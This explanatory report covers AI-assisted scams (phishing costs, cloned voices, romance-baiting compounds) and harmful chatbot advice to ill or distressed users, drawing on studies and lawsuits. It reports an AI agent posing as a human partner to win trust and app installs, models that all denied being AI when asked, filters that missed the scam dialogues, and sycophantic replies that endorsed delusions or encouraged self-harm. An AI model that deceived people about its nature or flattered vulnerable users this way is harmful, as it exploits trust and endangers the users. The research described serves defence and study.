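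Whether an attack meets Herley's condition for profit depends largely on what happens after the click. Heiding and colleagues assume that building the AI tool costs $16,120 in labour, that a successful phish brings in $136, and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks succeed, a range they borrowed from online marketing. Under these assumptions, a criminal in a low-wage country who gets a 54% click rate breaks even after 2,832 targets at the highest success rate and 45,860 at the lowest. With Braunschweig's 10.4% click rate, the criminal needs about 15,700 targets at the highest success rate and never breaks even at the lowest, because each email brings in slightly less than it costs. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the work of turning a click into money, so these results are optimistic for the criminal. However, a shared or stolen tool would remove most of the starting cost.

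Some attackers only want a way into an organisation, and one careless employee may be enough. If each person decides independently, generic emails with a 5.9% click rate have a 46% chance of getting at least one click in a firm of ten people, and personalised emails with a 10.4% click rate have a 67% chance. In a firm of a hundred, both are almost certain to get at least one. Personalisation therefore helps these attackers most against small organisations, and only with the first step of the break-in.

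### Filters, training and logins

Language models can also help catch phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails and asked how suspicious each one was. It flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. Screening a thousand emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model.

Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show how often such a filter would block genuine mail. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine emails would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 18, but it would block 150 emails a day in an office that receives 1,000 genuine ones. The phishing emails were not very varied either, since 301 came from the researchers' own tool. On 53 ordinary phishing emails, Claude's detection rate fell to 81%. GPT-4o did much worse, catching only 15% of the AI-written emails that the volunteers had received.

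Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, a clue that would help less against a criminal using a hijacked account. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can test their drafts on the same models until one gets through. They also note that a malicious email and an honest one can have identical wording, and they prefer systems that let recipients verify who sent a message.

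The university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of Czybik and colleagues' 3,949 emails. Filters do better once a campaign is under way and they can look for repeated features. In this case, the senders' names would have been enough to identify the emails. But defenders have little time. *Sunrise to Sunset* found that the average campaign lasts 21 hours from its launch to its last victim. Defenders depend on early reports from staff, which personalisation may reduce. In Francia and colleagues' survey, participants who did not intend to click were less likely to report emails with more personal detail and more likely to delete them.

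Staff training has done little in the largest trials. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had recently completed their annual security training did no better than others. Training pages that appeared after a click helped slightly, and Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the overall reduction in clicks at 1.7%. About 75% of employees spent a minute or less on those pages, according to HR Dive. SC Magazine UK's *Research* reports that 56% of the staff clicked at least once over the ten campaigns.

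Training after a click may do harm. In the experiment reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the participants were shown a voluntary training page when they clicked on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the half with no training page. Hydari and colleagues found that 20% of people who clicked on one email also clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Much of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the training page still raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that people learned that clicking had no consequences. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

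Czybik and colleagues consider technical limits on the damage the most reliable protection, since some people will always click. An organisation can restrict what each account may reach and separate the parts of its network, so that one stolen password gives access to very little. It can also require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, but a criminal can get around this by asking for the code on the fake page and using it immediately. Passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, are harder to steal this way because the device will use the key only on the website it was created for.

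Better logins don't protect people who type their card details into a fake page. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of the Reuters emails, had done that a few months earlier, after real scammers emailed him to say he owed delivery fees. His bank blocked the $200 charge.

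## Voice cloning, impersonation and romance scams

A scammer who sends a phishing email usually makes no money until the reader types something into a fake page, but a scammer who calls can ask for money directly. In the grandparent scam, which may take ten minutes from start to finish, someone who sounds like a grandchild phones in tears, says there has been a car crash or an arrest, and begs for cash within the hour.

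### One urgent call

Voice cloning software uses a short recording of a person to copy the pitch, accent and other qualities that make their voice recognisable. A criminal posing as someone's grandchild might take the recording from a video the grandchild posted online. The software can then read typed text aloud in that voice or convert the criminal's own speech during the call. Typed text is enough if the "grandchild" only has to sob two sentences before a "lawyer" takes the phone, because the grandparent has never heard the lawyer's voice and so it doesn't need to be cloned.

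In that version, the software's task has a planning depth of one. The criminal finds the recording, identifies the grandparents, invents the emergency and arranges to collect the money. The thieves who imitated the voice of an energy executive's boss did similar work themselves.

A fairly rough clone can still work. A phone line removes some of the detail in a voice, and crying or a bad connection can explain any remaining flaws. The grandparent is also worried about the grandchild and probably isn't listening for flaws. Someone who could identify a clone in a quiet listening test might still pay, so listeners' accuracy in such tests is a poor guide to the share of calls that end in payment.

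Cloned calls are harder to scale than emails because each one needs a recording of a voice and the phone number of someone who would recognise it. Suppose finding both takes ten minutes, which costs about 38 cents at the worldwide average wage of $2.25 an hour. If a successful call brings in $2,000, Herley's condition holds when at least one family in about 5,300 would pay. This estimate excludes the cost of making the call and collecting the money, but the cost of the research alone would not deter many criminals.

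Even so, the recorded losses from distress calls of this kind are small, at just over $5 million in 2025 according to Techlicious's report on the FBI's figures. Many families presumably never complain to the FBI. Most impersonators also don't need a familiar voice, because they play roles that any confident stranger could. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, the most common roles were a technical support worker (19% of scams), a bank employee (15%), an official or police officer (14%) and a financial adviser (13%).

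One woman told Gallup's interviewers that after she posted online about her two missing cats, a caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed emergency vet. The vet asked for more than $780 for surgery and had a convincing answer to every question. The scam she described would not have required AI. Another victim sent $60 to a scammer who had taken over the social media account of a friend who sometimes needed a loan.

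### How quickly people pay

PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that nearly two-thirds of victims pay within 24 hours of first contact. It takes its estimate of total losses from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit that surveys the public every year. (The headline's $422 billion appears to be a slip, since the article's text and the Alliance both give $442 billion.)

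The Global Anti-Scam Alliance did publish a figure of nearly two-thirds, but it measures the time between a person's first and last contact with the scammer. In the Alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025*, 26,817 people who had experienced a scam reported this time, which was minutes for 47% and hours for another 17%. Only 11,447 of them had lost any money. The figure therefore includes people who hung up on a fake bank after two minutes, and leaves out people who paid on the first day but spent a month asking the scammer for a refund.

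A separate American survey does support the claim about payment. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 15,110 consumers for the payments company Block and found that nearly two-thirds of the scam victims among them had paid within 24 hours (*53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank*).

*Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026), the Alliance's press release from November, puts the share of scams completed within a day much lower, at one in five. Scammers are unlikely to have slowed down that much in a year. As the Alliance explains in *Measuring What Matters*, it had changed its method to separate people who encountered a scam from those who interacted with the scammer and those who lost money. The share of adults who said they had lost money fell from 23% to 9% between the two reports, so the old and new figures are hardly comparable.

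Many scams seem to be quick, but what share is unclear. The quick ones may not be the costliest. Investment fraud, which can involve weeks or months of grooming, caused $8.6 billion in losses, the most of any type in the 2025 list from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

### Inside a romance scam

Romance scams depend on months of affection, so they seem like a strong counterexample to the idea that scams need little planning. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how criminals combine romance with fake investments. It draws on interviews with five victims and 145 insiders from operations in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates run compounds that hold thousands of workers. Of the insiders, 115 were ordinary scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as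 managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The scam has three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send texts that seem to have reached a wrong number, or approach people through fake dating profiles. In the first few chats, they learn the person's job, family, daily schedule and investing experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

The Line lasts for weeks or months. A worker writes to the victim every day, posing as a friend or lover who is usually rich and self-made, and gradually brings up successful investments. Once the victim trusts the worker, a senior colleague takes over and the Sinker begins. The victim puts money into a fake trading platform, sees it grow and may be able to withdraw a little. The scammers then make larger and more urgent demands, and block withdrawals with invented fees and frozen accounts.

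In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, the Hook and the Line. The other 13% handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technology. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the figure comes only from this division's floor plans and staffing data.

The conversations needed little skill. A Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting from scripts and being trained to give targets "emotional value". Another survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it.

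The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate, and suggest replies to messages pasted in from victims. Short face-swapped video calls were also routine. Some groups were trying out a system in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once, but this was much less common.

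Nobody reported that a model ran the whole Line stage. Insiders gave cost as the main reason, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than paid access to a model. Squire's marketplace conversations were cheap, but they were also short. Months of daily chat could run to thousands of messages, and the model has to process some of the history again for each reply. The workers are cheap because debt and threats of violence keep them from leaving.

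Herley's model implies that syndicates would drop fewer targets early if language models became cheap enough to do the chatting. Syndicates might, for example, keep messaging someone who replied only twice a week.

### A week with an AI partner

To test whether a model could handle the Line stage, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Of the 32 people who started the main study, 10 dropped out, leaving 22.

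Each morning the agent assembled instructions containing the partner's backstory, the day's agenda, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the replies. Other components broke long replies into short texts, added typing errors and delays, and kept the partner offline overnight. If the volunteer went quiet, a model assessed whether a friendly message would be welcome.

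The human partners came from the lead researcher's university and had six hours of training. They had similar personas and followed the same general approach, based on real scam playbooks. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

About 46% of the volunteers did what the AI partner asked, compared with 18% for the human partner. The AI partner also scored higher on the combined measure of trust (p = 0.007), especially on emotional trust. It scored higher on reliability and on a scale of online trust too, but those differences were not statistically significant. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive". The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, even though the instructions set the same minimum time for both.

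Of the 22 volunteers, about ten (46%) installed the app the AI recommended and about four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how many people installed both. In a standard exact test for paired data, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If no one installed both, it is about 0.18. The requests also differed in their pretexts and in the type of app. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app.

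The comparison with human scammers is uncertain too. The university's partners chatted as part of their normal work, without the months of practice that real scammers get or the threats that many of them work under. Gressel and colleagues accept that professionals would probably do better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings, so the 46% cannot be used as an estimate of how many people would lose money. The study does show that a 2025 model could keep up a warm relationship for a week with people who believed it was human, which is most of a Line worker's job.

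Some volunteers had doubts, often because their partner knew so much. One asked their partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The volunteers also had a human partner for comparison and knew that exactly one of the two was an AI, which real victims never know.

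### Where the plan sits

The trial lasted a week and involved hundreds of small choices about what to write, but people had already made most of the larger decisions.

| Decision | In the scam compounds | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to approach | Workers and their teams, using screening rules | Researchers |
| Backstory and personality | Playbook and managers | Researchers |
| Aim of each day's conversation | Playbook | Researchers, in a seven-day agenda |
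| Wording of the next message | Worker, often with ChatGPT | Language model |
| Whether to revive a silent chat | Worker | Language model |
| When to make the main request | Senior staff, after the handover | Researchers, on day seven |

The playbook and the managers supply most of the plan for a romance scam. The model in the trial had to write a suitable next message and sometimes decide whether to send one. This is close to a planning depth of one, repeated for a week.

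Mistakes rarely ended a relationship, although a contradiction in one message could spoil everything that followed. The agent forgot one participant's name and at times introduced itself again, and an apology for being forgetful was enough to smooth things over. A wrong move in stacking blocks can't be repaired that way. If a week's chat contained 300 messages and each had a 1% chance of ending the relationship, only about 5% of the relationships would survive. Contradictions might still pile up over several months, but the trial was too short to show whether they would.

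Planning matters more in the Sinker. Insiders described it as a job for the most skilled staff, who have to read the victim's mood, respond to resistance and manage the fake profits and the laundering at the same time. They considered it too important to hand to a machine. An AI agent that ran the whole scam would have to make these decisions itself, which would require much deeper planning.

Safety filters also struggle to catch the model's part in a scam when the plan is kept outside the conversation. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues covering the Hook and the Line, and ran them through three moderation tools. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which contain obvious threats, but flagged only 2% of the romance dialogues. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of them. Both tools flagged the romance dialogues only for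 irrelevant reasons. For example, OpenAI's tool mistook an affectionate joke about awkwardness for harassment.

The researchers want filters to follow a conversation over time and look for signs such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of money. This might catch a scam that a model ran from start to finish. It would be less effective against scam compounds, where a senior colleague may take over before money comes up and may not use the model.

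Asking the model whether it is human didn't work either. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's instructions, which told them not to reveal that they were AI, and asked each model five direct questions, 20 times each. All 300 replies kept up the pretence of being human.

### Counting fraud that involved AI

In 2025, IC3 began to report AI-related fraud separately. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received (2.2%) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in total losses (4.3%). That averages about $39,900 per AI-related complaint, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

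AI does not necessarily double the damage, because $632 million of the AI total came from investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI. Older people do not stand out much either. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that they account for $352 million of the AI-related losses. That is 39%, while people over 60 suffered about 37% of all losses, based on figures in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

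The FBI's count depends on victims noticing AI and mentioning it, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. The FBI says its numbers could be too low, iTnews reports in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The interviews with insiders suggest they are far too low for romance-baiting. All 34 of the later interviewees described using ChatGPT daily, but AI appears in only about 7% of the investment losses reported to IC3. Victims have no way of knowing that a scam worker ran each message through a chatbot.

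Gallup asked people who had lost money to a scam in 2025, or who lived with someone who had, whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and 12% said yes. Each respondent described only the scam that took the most money, and the 12% is a share of these scams, not of the money lost. About a tenth of the sample had such a scam to describe, so the 12% is based on roughly 50 or 60 accounts. Some of those people may have blamed AI for an ordinary fake website.

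Gallup estimates that American adults lost $68 billion to scams, more than four times the $16 billion reported to the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency. Only 13% of scams were reported to the commission or federal law enforcement. But the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578, so a few large losses strongly influence the estimate.

Worldwide totals are even less certain. The Alliance estimated losses of more than $1.03 trillion in *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) and $442 billion a year later. It now asks people to confirm large losses and excludes implausible answers, but it still extrapolates from few victims. In France, 129 people who had lost money represent about 2.9 million. These totals can't reliably show a trend in AI fraud.

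### How much fraud AI caused

Fraud that involves AI would often have happened without it. Suppose a scam compound steals $100 million a year using scripts and human translators, then $110 million after its workers start using ChatGPT. All $110 million involves AI, but AI caused only the extra $10 million. If the compound had instead stolen the same $100 million with fewer workers, AI would have caused none of the losses but would have made the crime more profitable.

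None of the loss figures measures this difference. Losses reported to IC3 rose by 26% in 2025, but criminals also found new victims, and existing victims may have become more willing to report. The compounds had already grown into an industry using trafficked people and scripts, which suggests that they would have stolen some of what they now steal with AI's help even without it.

Some uses of AI probably add more victims than others. Polishing the English of a worker who already writes well enough may change little. Translation can give scammers access to whole countries, and insiders said that ChatGPT let them approach people in Arabic, Portuguese, Italian and other languages at a native level. A cloned voice clearly matters if the victim would only have paid a grandchild, but not if a fake police officer would have persuaded them anyway.

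The trial of AI partners comes closest to a causal comparison, because the same volunteers dealt with both a human and a machine. But it compared an AI partner with amateurs, on a request that cost nothing. A better estimate would need records from inside a scam operation before and after it adopted a model, which syndicates do not publish.

### Accounts, payments and phone calls

A criminal who can generate unlimited text for free still needs accounts to approach people from and somewhere to receive the money. Workers in the compounds set up social media profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. Erin West, who runs the scam prevention group Operation Shamrock, told PYMNTS that a profile or a WhatsApp number can also lead investigators to another person, a shell company or a cloud account full of identifying details.

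Scammers can easily get fake trading platforms. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy with source code cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*, the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized 503 scam websites and restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency. At the survivor's price, replacing all 503 sites would cost roughly $100,000. Losing the money hurts a syndicate far more, but $700 million is less than 1% of the $75 billion that, by an estimate Gressel and colleagues cite, passed through scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts in four years. Moving money is therefore a weak point for syndicates, but it does not yet constrain them much.

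Police can also raid scam centres. Dubai's police led an operation that arrested at least 276 people and dismantled at least nine centres, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). However, Gressel and colleagues expect raids to push syndicates towards AI models, which don't need housing. Raids would still be worth carrying out to free people from forced labour, but they may become less effective against the fraud itself.

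Banks have the best chance to stop a payment before the money is gone. A delay works particularly well against urgent calls, because a grandparent who has to wait until the next day will probably have spoken to the real grandchild by then. It should help less with a romance scam, where the victim may trust the scammer just as much the next day. A bank would have to notice that the payment is unusual for the customer and then convince a customer who doesn't want its help. In the Alliance's 2026 survey, 71% of people supported letting banks block suspected high-value scam payments without permission, though they may feel differently when the payment is their own.

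Brazil's central bank has ordered banks not to carry out transactions when they suspect fraud, according to a prosecutor in the Alliance's 2025 report. It is also improving a system for returning stolen money sent through Pix, the country's instant payment network. These measures fit the problem well, because a criminal who receives an instant payment can transfer the money again before the victim has finished the call.

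Most victims get nothing back (66% in Gallup's survey). In the Alliance's 2025 survey, 74% of those who lost money reported it to the payment service, and 30% got at least part of it back. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer scams. Refunds give banks a reason to invest in prevention, but they may make some customers less careful, and the criminal may still keep the money while the bank bears the loss.

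National figures are only weak evidence of whether such measures work. ScamInfo.ai's *Scammers Are Changing Their Tactics, ScamInfo Meta-Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that Australians lost A$2.18 billion in 2025, nearly 30% below the peak in 2022, and credits action by banks, phone companies and online platforms. Losses still rose by 7.8% in 2025, and the comparison with 2022 cannot separate the effects of individual measures. In Britain, payment fraud losses grew for a second year, to £1.28 billion, but that total includes kinds of fraud that the refund rules don't cover, so it is a poor test of those rules.

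When a caller claims to be somebody real, the victim can simply hang up and dial a number they already have for the grandchild, the bank or the police. The woman with the missing cats discovered the scam when her husband phoned the police department. One accountant told Gallup that her workplace has a second person phone the recipient to confirm the details before a wire transfer. The same check could have protected another victim, who changed an employee's bank details on payroll day in response to an email.

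Phone networks can help by checking that the number on the screen is genuine, but a genuine number does not show who is speaking. People's checks are also often weak. In the Alliance's 2025 survey, 27% of respondents looked for spelling and grammar mistakes, which a language model rarely makes.

Calling back does not expose a romance scam, because the number belongs to the scammer and there is no real partner to reach. Gressel and colleagues suggest giving an online partner tasks that people do better than models, such as counting or spatial puzzles. These tests may stop working as models improve, and they already fail to detect human scammers, such as trafficked workers following a script.

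## Harmful advice to vulnerable users

When a chatbot gives dangerous advice to somebody who is ill or in distress, usually nobody intends or plans the harm, unlike in a romance scam, where the scammer plans how to get the victim's money. The user describes only part of the situation, and the model misses or misreads the danger. Its reply then supports what the user already thinks, because training tends to reward agreeable replies. The user acts on the advice without a nurse, friend or relative checking it first.

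A model can give harmful advice in a single reply, so the planning depth is one. Advice is also the most common kind of request to ChatGPT, at 28.1% of the total, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* reports that people often ask about their health because they can't see a doctor right away.

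### Medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. In the study, 1,298 UK adults each received up to two of ten invented scenarios. They had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

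The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use anything they normally would at home, which mostly meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
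| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% | not reported |
| Participant, after using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did, but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

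Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information from the user, who mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. This accounted for part of the loss, but a larger share came afterwards, when participants omitted from their answers a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were bad at choosing between them.

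Some of the advice was dangerous. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The study took place in late 2024, and today's models are much stronger. They may also be better at asking about missing symptoms, which would matter more than extra medical knowledge because the older models already had most of the knowledge these scenarios required. Finding out would require another trial with real people. When the researchers replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so a test with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

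The participants were not ill, and fear might make people more or less careful. The results also don't show that asking a chatbot is more dangerous than searching the web. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

### Why chatbots agree with people

Developers shape a model's behaviour in post-training, the further training it gets after learning from a large body of text. They often have people compare possible replies, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. If people like being told they are right, this rewards sycophancy, even though nobody intended it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) say this has probably already happened.

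A chatbot can flatter users in ways other than agreeing with them about facts. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it both contradicts and flatters them. There is often no correct answer to check such a reply against.

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Given a separate set of statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This is probably a gap in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was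 zero by design.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Compared with the other group, those whose model endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again, which gives developers a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

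The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given agreeable ones. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

None of the experiments included a neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. The experiments measured what people intended to do about everyday disputes, straight after one conversation, and a person in a crisis may react differently.

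Making a chatbot sound less gushing is unlikely to fix this. In Cheng and colleagues' test, participants' judgments did not depend on whether the replies sounded warm or machine-like. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Its participants easily told a highly sycophantic chatbot from a mild one, mostly by its uncritical agreement and obsequiousness. People can therefore notice flattery when asked about it in a questionnaire, but many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the agreeable model objective or fair.

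There is less evidence about long-term use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Talking through personal dilemmas with a sycophantic model made participants feel good at the time, but did not make them humbler about their opinions or closer to the people around them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users credit validation with improving their mental health. Comfort may be what a lonely person needs, and it is dangerous mainly when it supports a dangerous belief.

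### Months of conversation, one reply at a time

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, a friend opened her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT acting as a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist had not known she was suicidal, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). No one else was in a position to check the chatbot's replies, and nobody can tell whether different ones would have saved her.

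A harmful conversation can last for months while the system plans nothing beyond its next reply. *DelusionEval* (Moore and Mock, 2026) gave other models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and examined what each model wrote next. The models gave harmful replies, such as endorsing a delusion, substantially more often when they saw more of the history. They could not have been following a plan from earlier in the conversation, because a different model had written the chatbot's side of it. Newer or larger models did not do better on every kind of behaviour.

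OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, according to News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025). ChatGPT might refer a user to a helpline when they first mention suicide but fail to do so much later. One likely reason is that a model tends to continue the pattern of a conversation, so after two hundred friendly, agreeable messages it tends to keep agreeing. The warning sign may also be far back in the conversation, so the latest question looks harmless by itself.

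### Delusional spirals

The most detailed records of such conversations come from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and all of them treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The messages were spread across 4,761 conversations, and the typical conversation had only 14 messages.

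More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm about 10% of the time. When users expressed thoughts of violence against others, the chatbots discouraged violence only about 17% of the time. The paper gives two rates for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%.

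We can't tell from these 19 people how common such replies are, because many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Most of the chats used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Another model labelled most of the messages, and its labels matched the human majority 78% of the time. Two researchers checked every message it had marked as suicidal or violent. Moore and colleagues also found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may become romantic.

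Constant agreement from a chatbot could draw even a sensible person into a delusional spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead this user into false certainty. In a simpler example, somebody gives a strange idea a 10% chance of being true and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false. If the chatbot would in fact agree either way, its agreement is not evidence, but this person will still be 78% sure after five agreeing replies and 99% sure after ten.

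*AI Psychosis* (2026) warns that harm can build up from messages that would each pass a safety check, so tests that use a single question will miss it. The researchers tried a fairly simple remedy, which was to score the user's latest message for delusional language and give the score to the model. Conversations then became less delusional or at least escalated more slowly.

Models can recognise a user's distress and still fail to intervene. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations in which a simulated user becomes increasingly distressed, with or without a delusion. The models detected the distress about equally well in both. But once the distress was serious, the smaller open models often failed to intervene if the user was also delusional. When these models validated what a delusional user had said, the reply was unsafe 73% to 81% of the time, compared with 28% to 38% for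 users who were only distressed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, although Claude was more dismissive. A dismissive reply is also risky, because the user may move to a more agreeable chatbot.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the only large-scale estimates of how many ChatGPT users may be vulnerable. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these rates amounted to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimate for users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT was also 0.15%. The three groups overlap.

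These figures count people in distress, not people harmed by a reply. Many of these users were presumably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some will have received good advice. The weekly figures can't be added up over a year because the same person may appear in many weeks.

OpenAI also warns that its detection system makes mistakes, which matter a great deal when the condition is rare. If the system caught every suicidal user and wrongly flagged just one in 2,000 of the others, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. But the system may also miss people who only hint at their intentions.

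The rates are now more than a year old, and OpenAI's further reports on this work in February and May 2026 included no new ones. The old rates would give 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania among the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI announced in September 2026. This is only a rough guess, because people who joined in the past year may use ChatGPT differently.

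### What safer models have achieved

OpenAI released its estimates together with an update to GPT-5, then its default model. The company reports that in actual conversations about suicide and self-harm, the update cut replies that fell short of its standards by about 65%. On a deliberately hard test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. On a similar test for psychosis and other serious symptoms, it rose from 27% to 92%, a large gain partly because the earlier version did so poorly.

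Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what a good reply is. The larger problem is that OpenAI set the standard, built the tests and reported the results, which cover only the model's replies and not what happened to users afterwards.

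Growth in use can also offset some of the gain. If the share of bad replies fell by 65% but use grew by half, as the number of weekly users did over the following year, the total number of bad replies would fall by only a little under half.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with danger that builds up gradually. A user might hint at suicide on Monday, then ask an innocent-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. ChatGPT can now keep a short note of the earlier warning sign for a limited time and use it when answering the later question. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, this improved safe replies by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean going from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

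### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine's parents, Matt and Maria, sued OpenAI in 2025 after he died by suicide at 16. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms prohibit users from seeking advice on self-harm.

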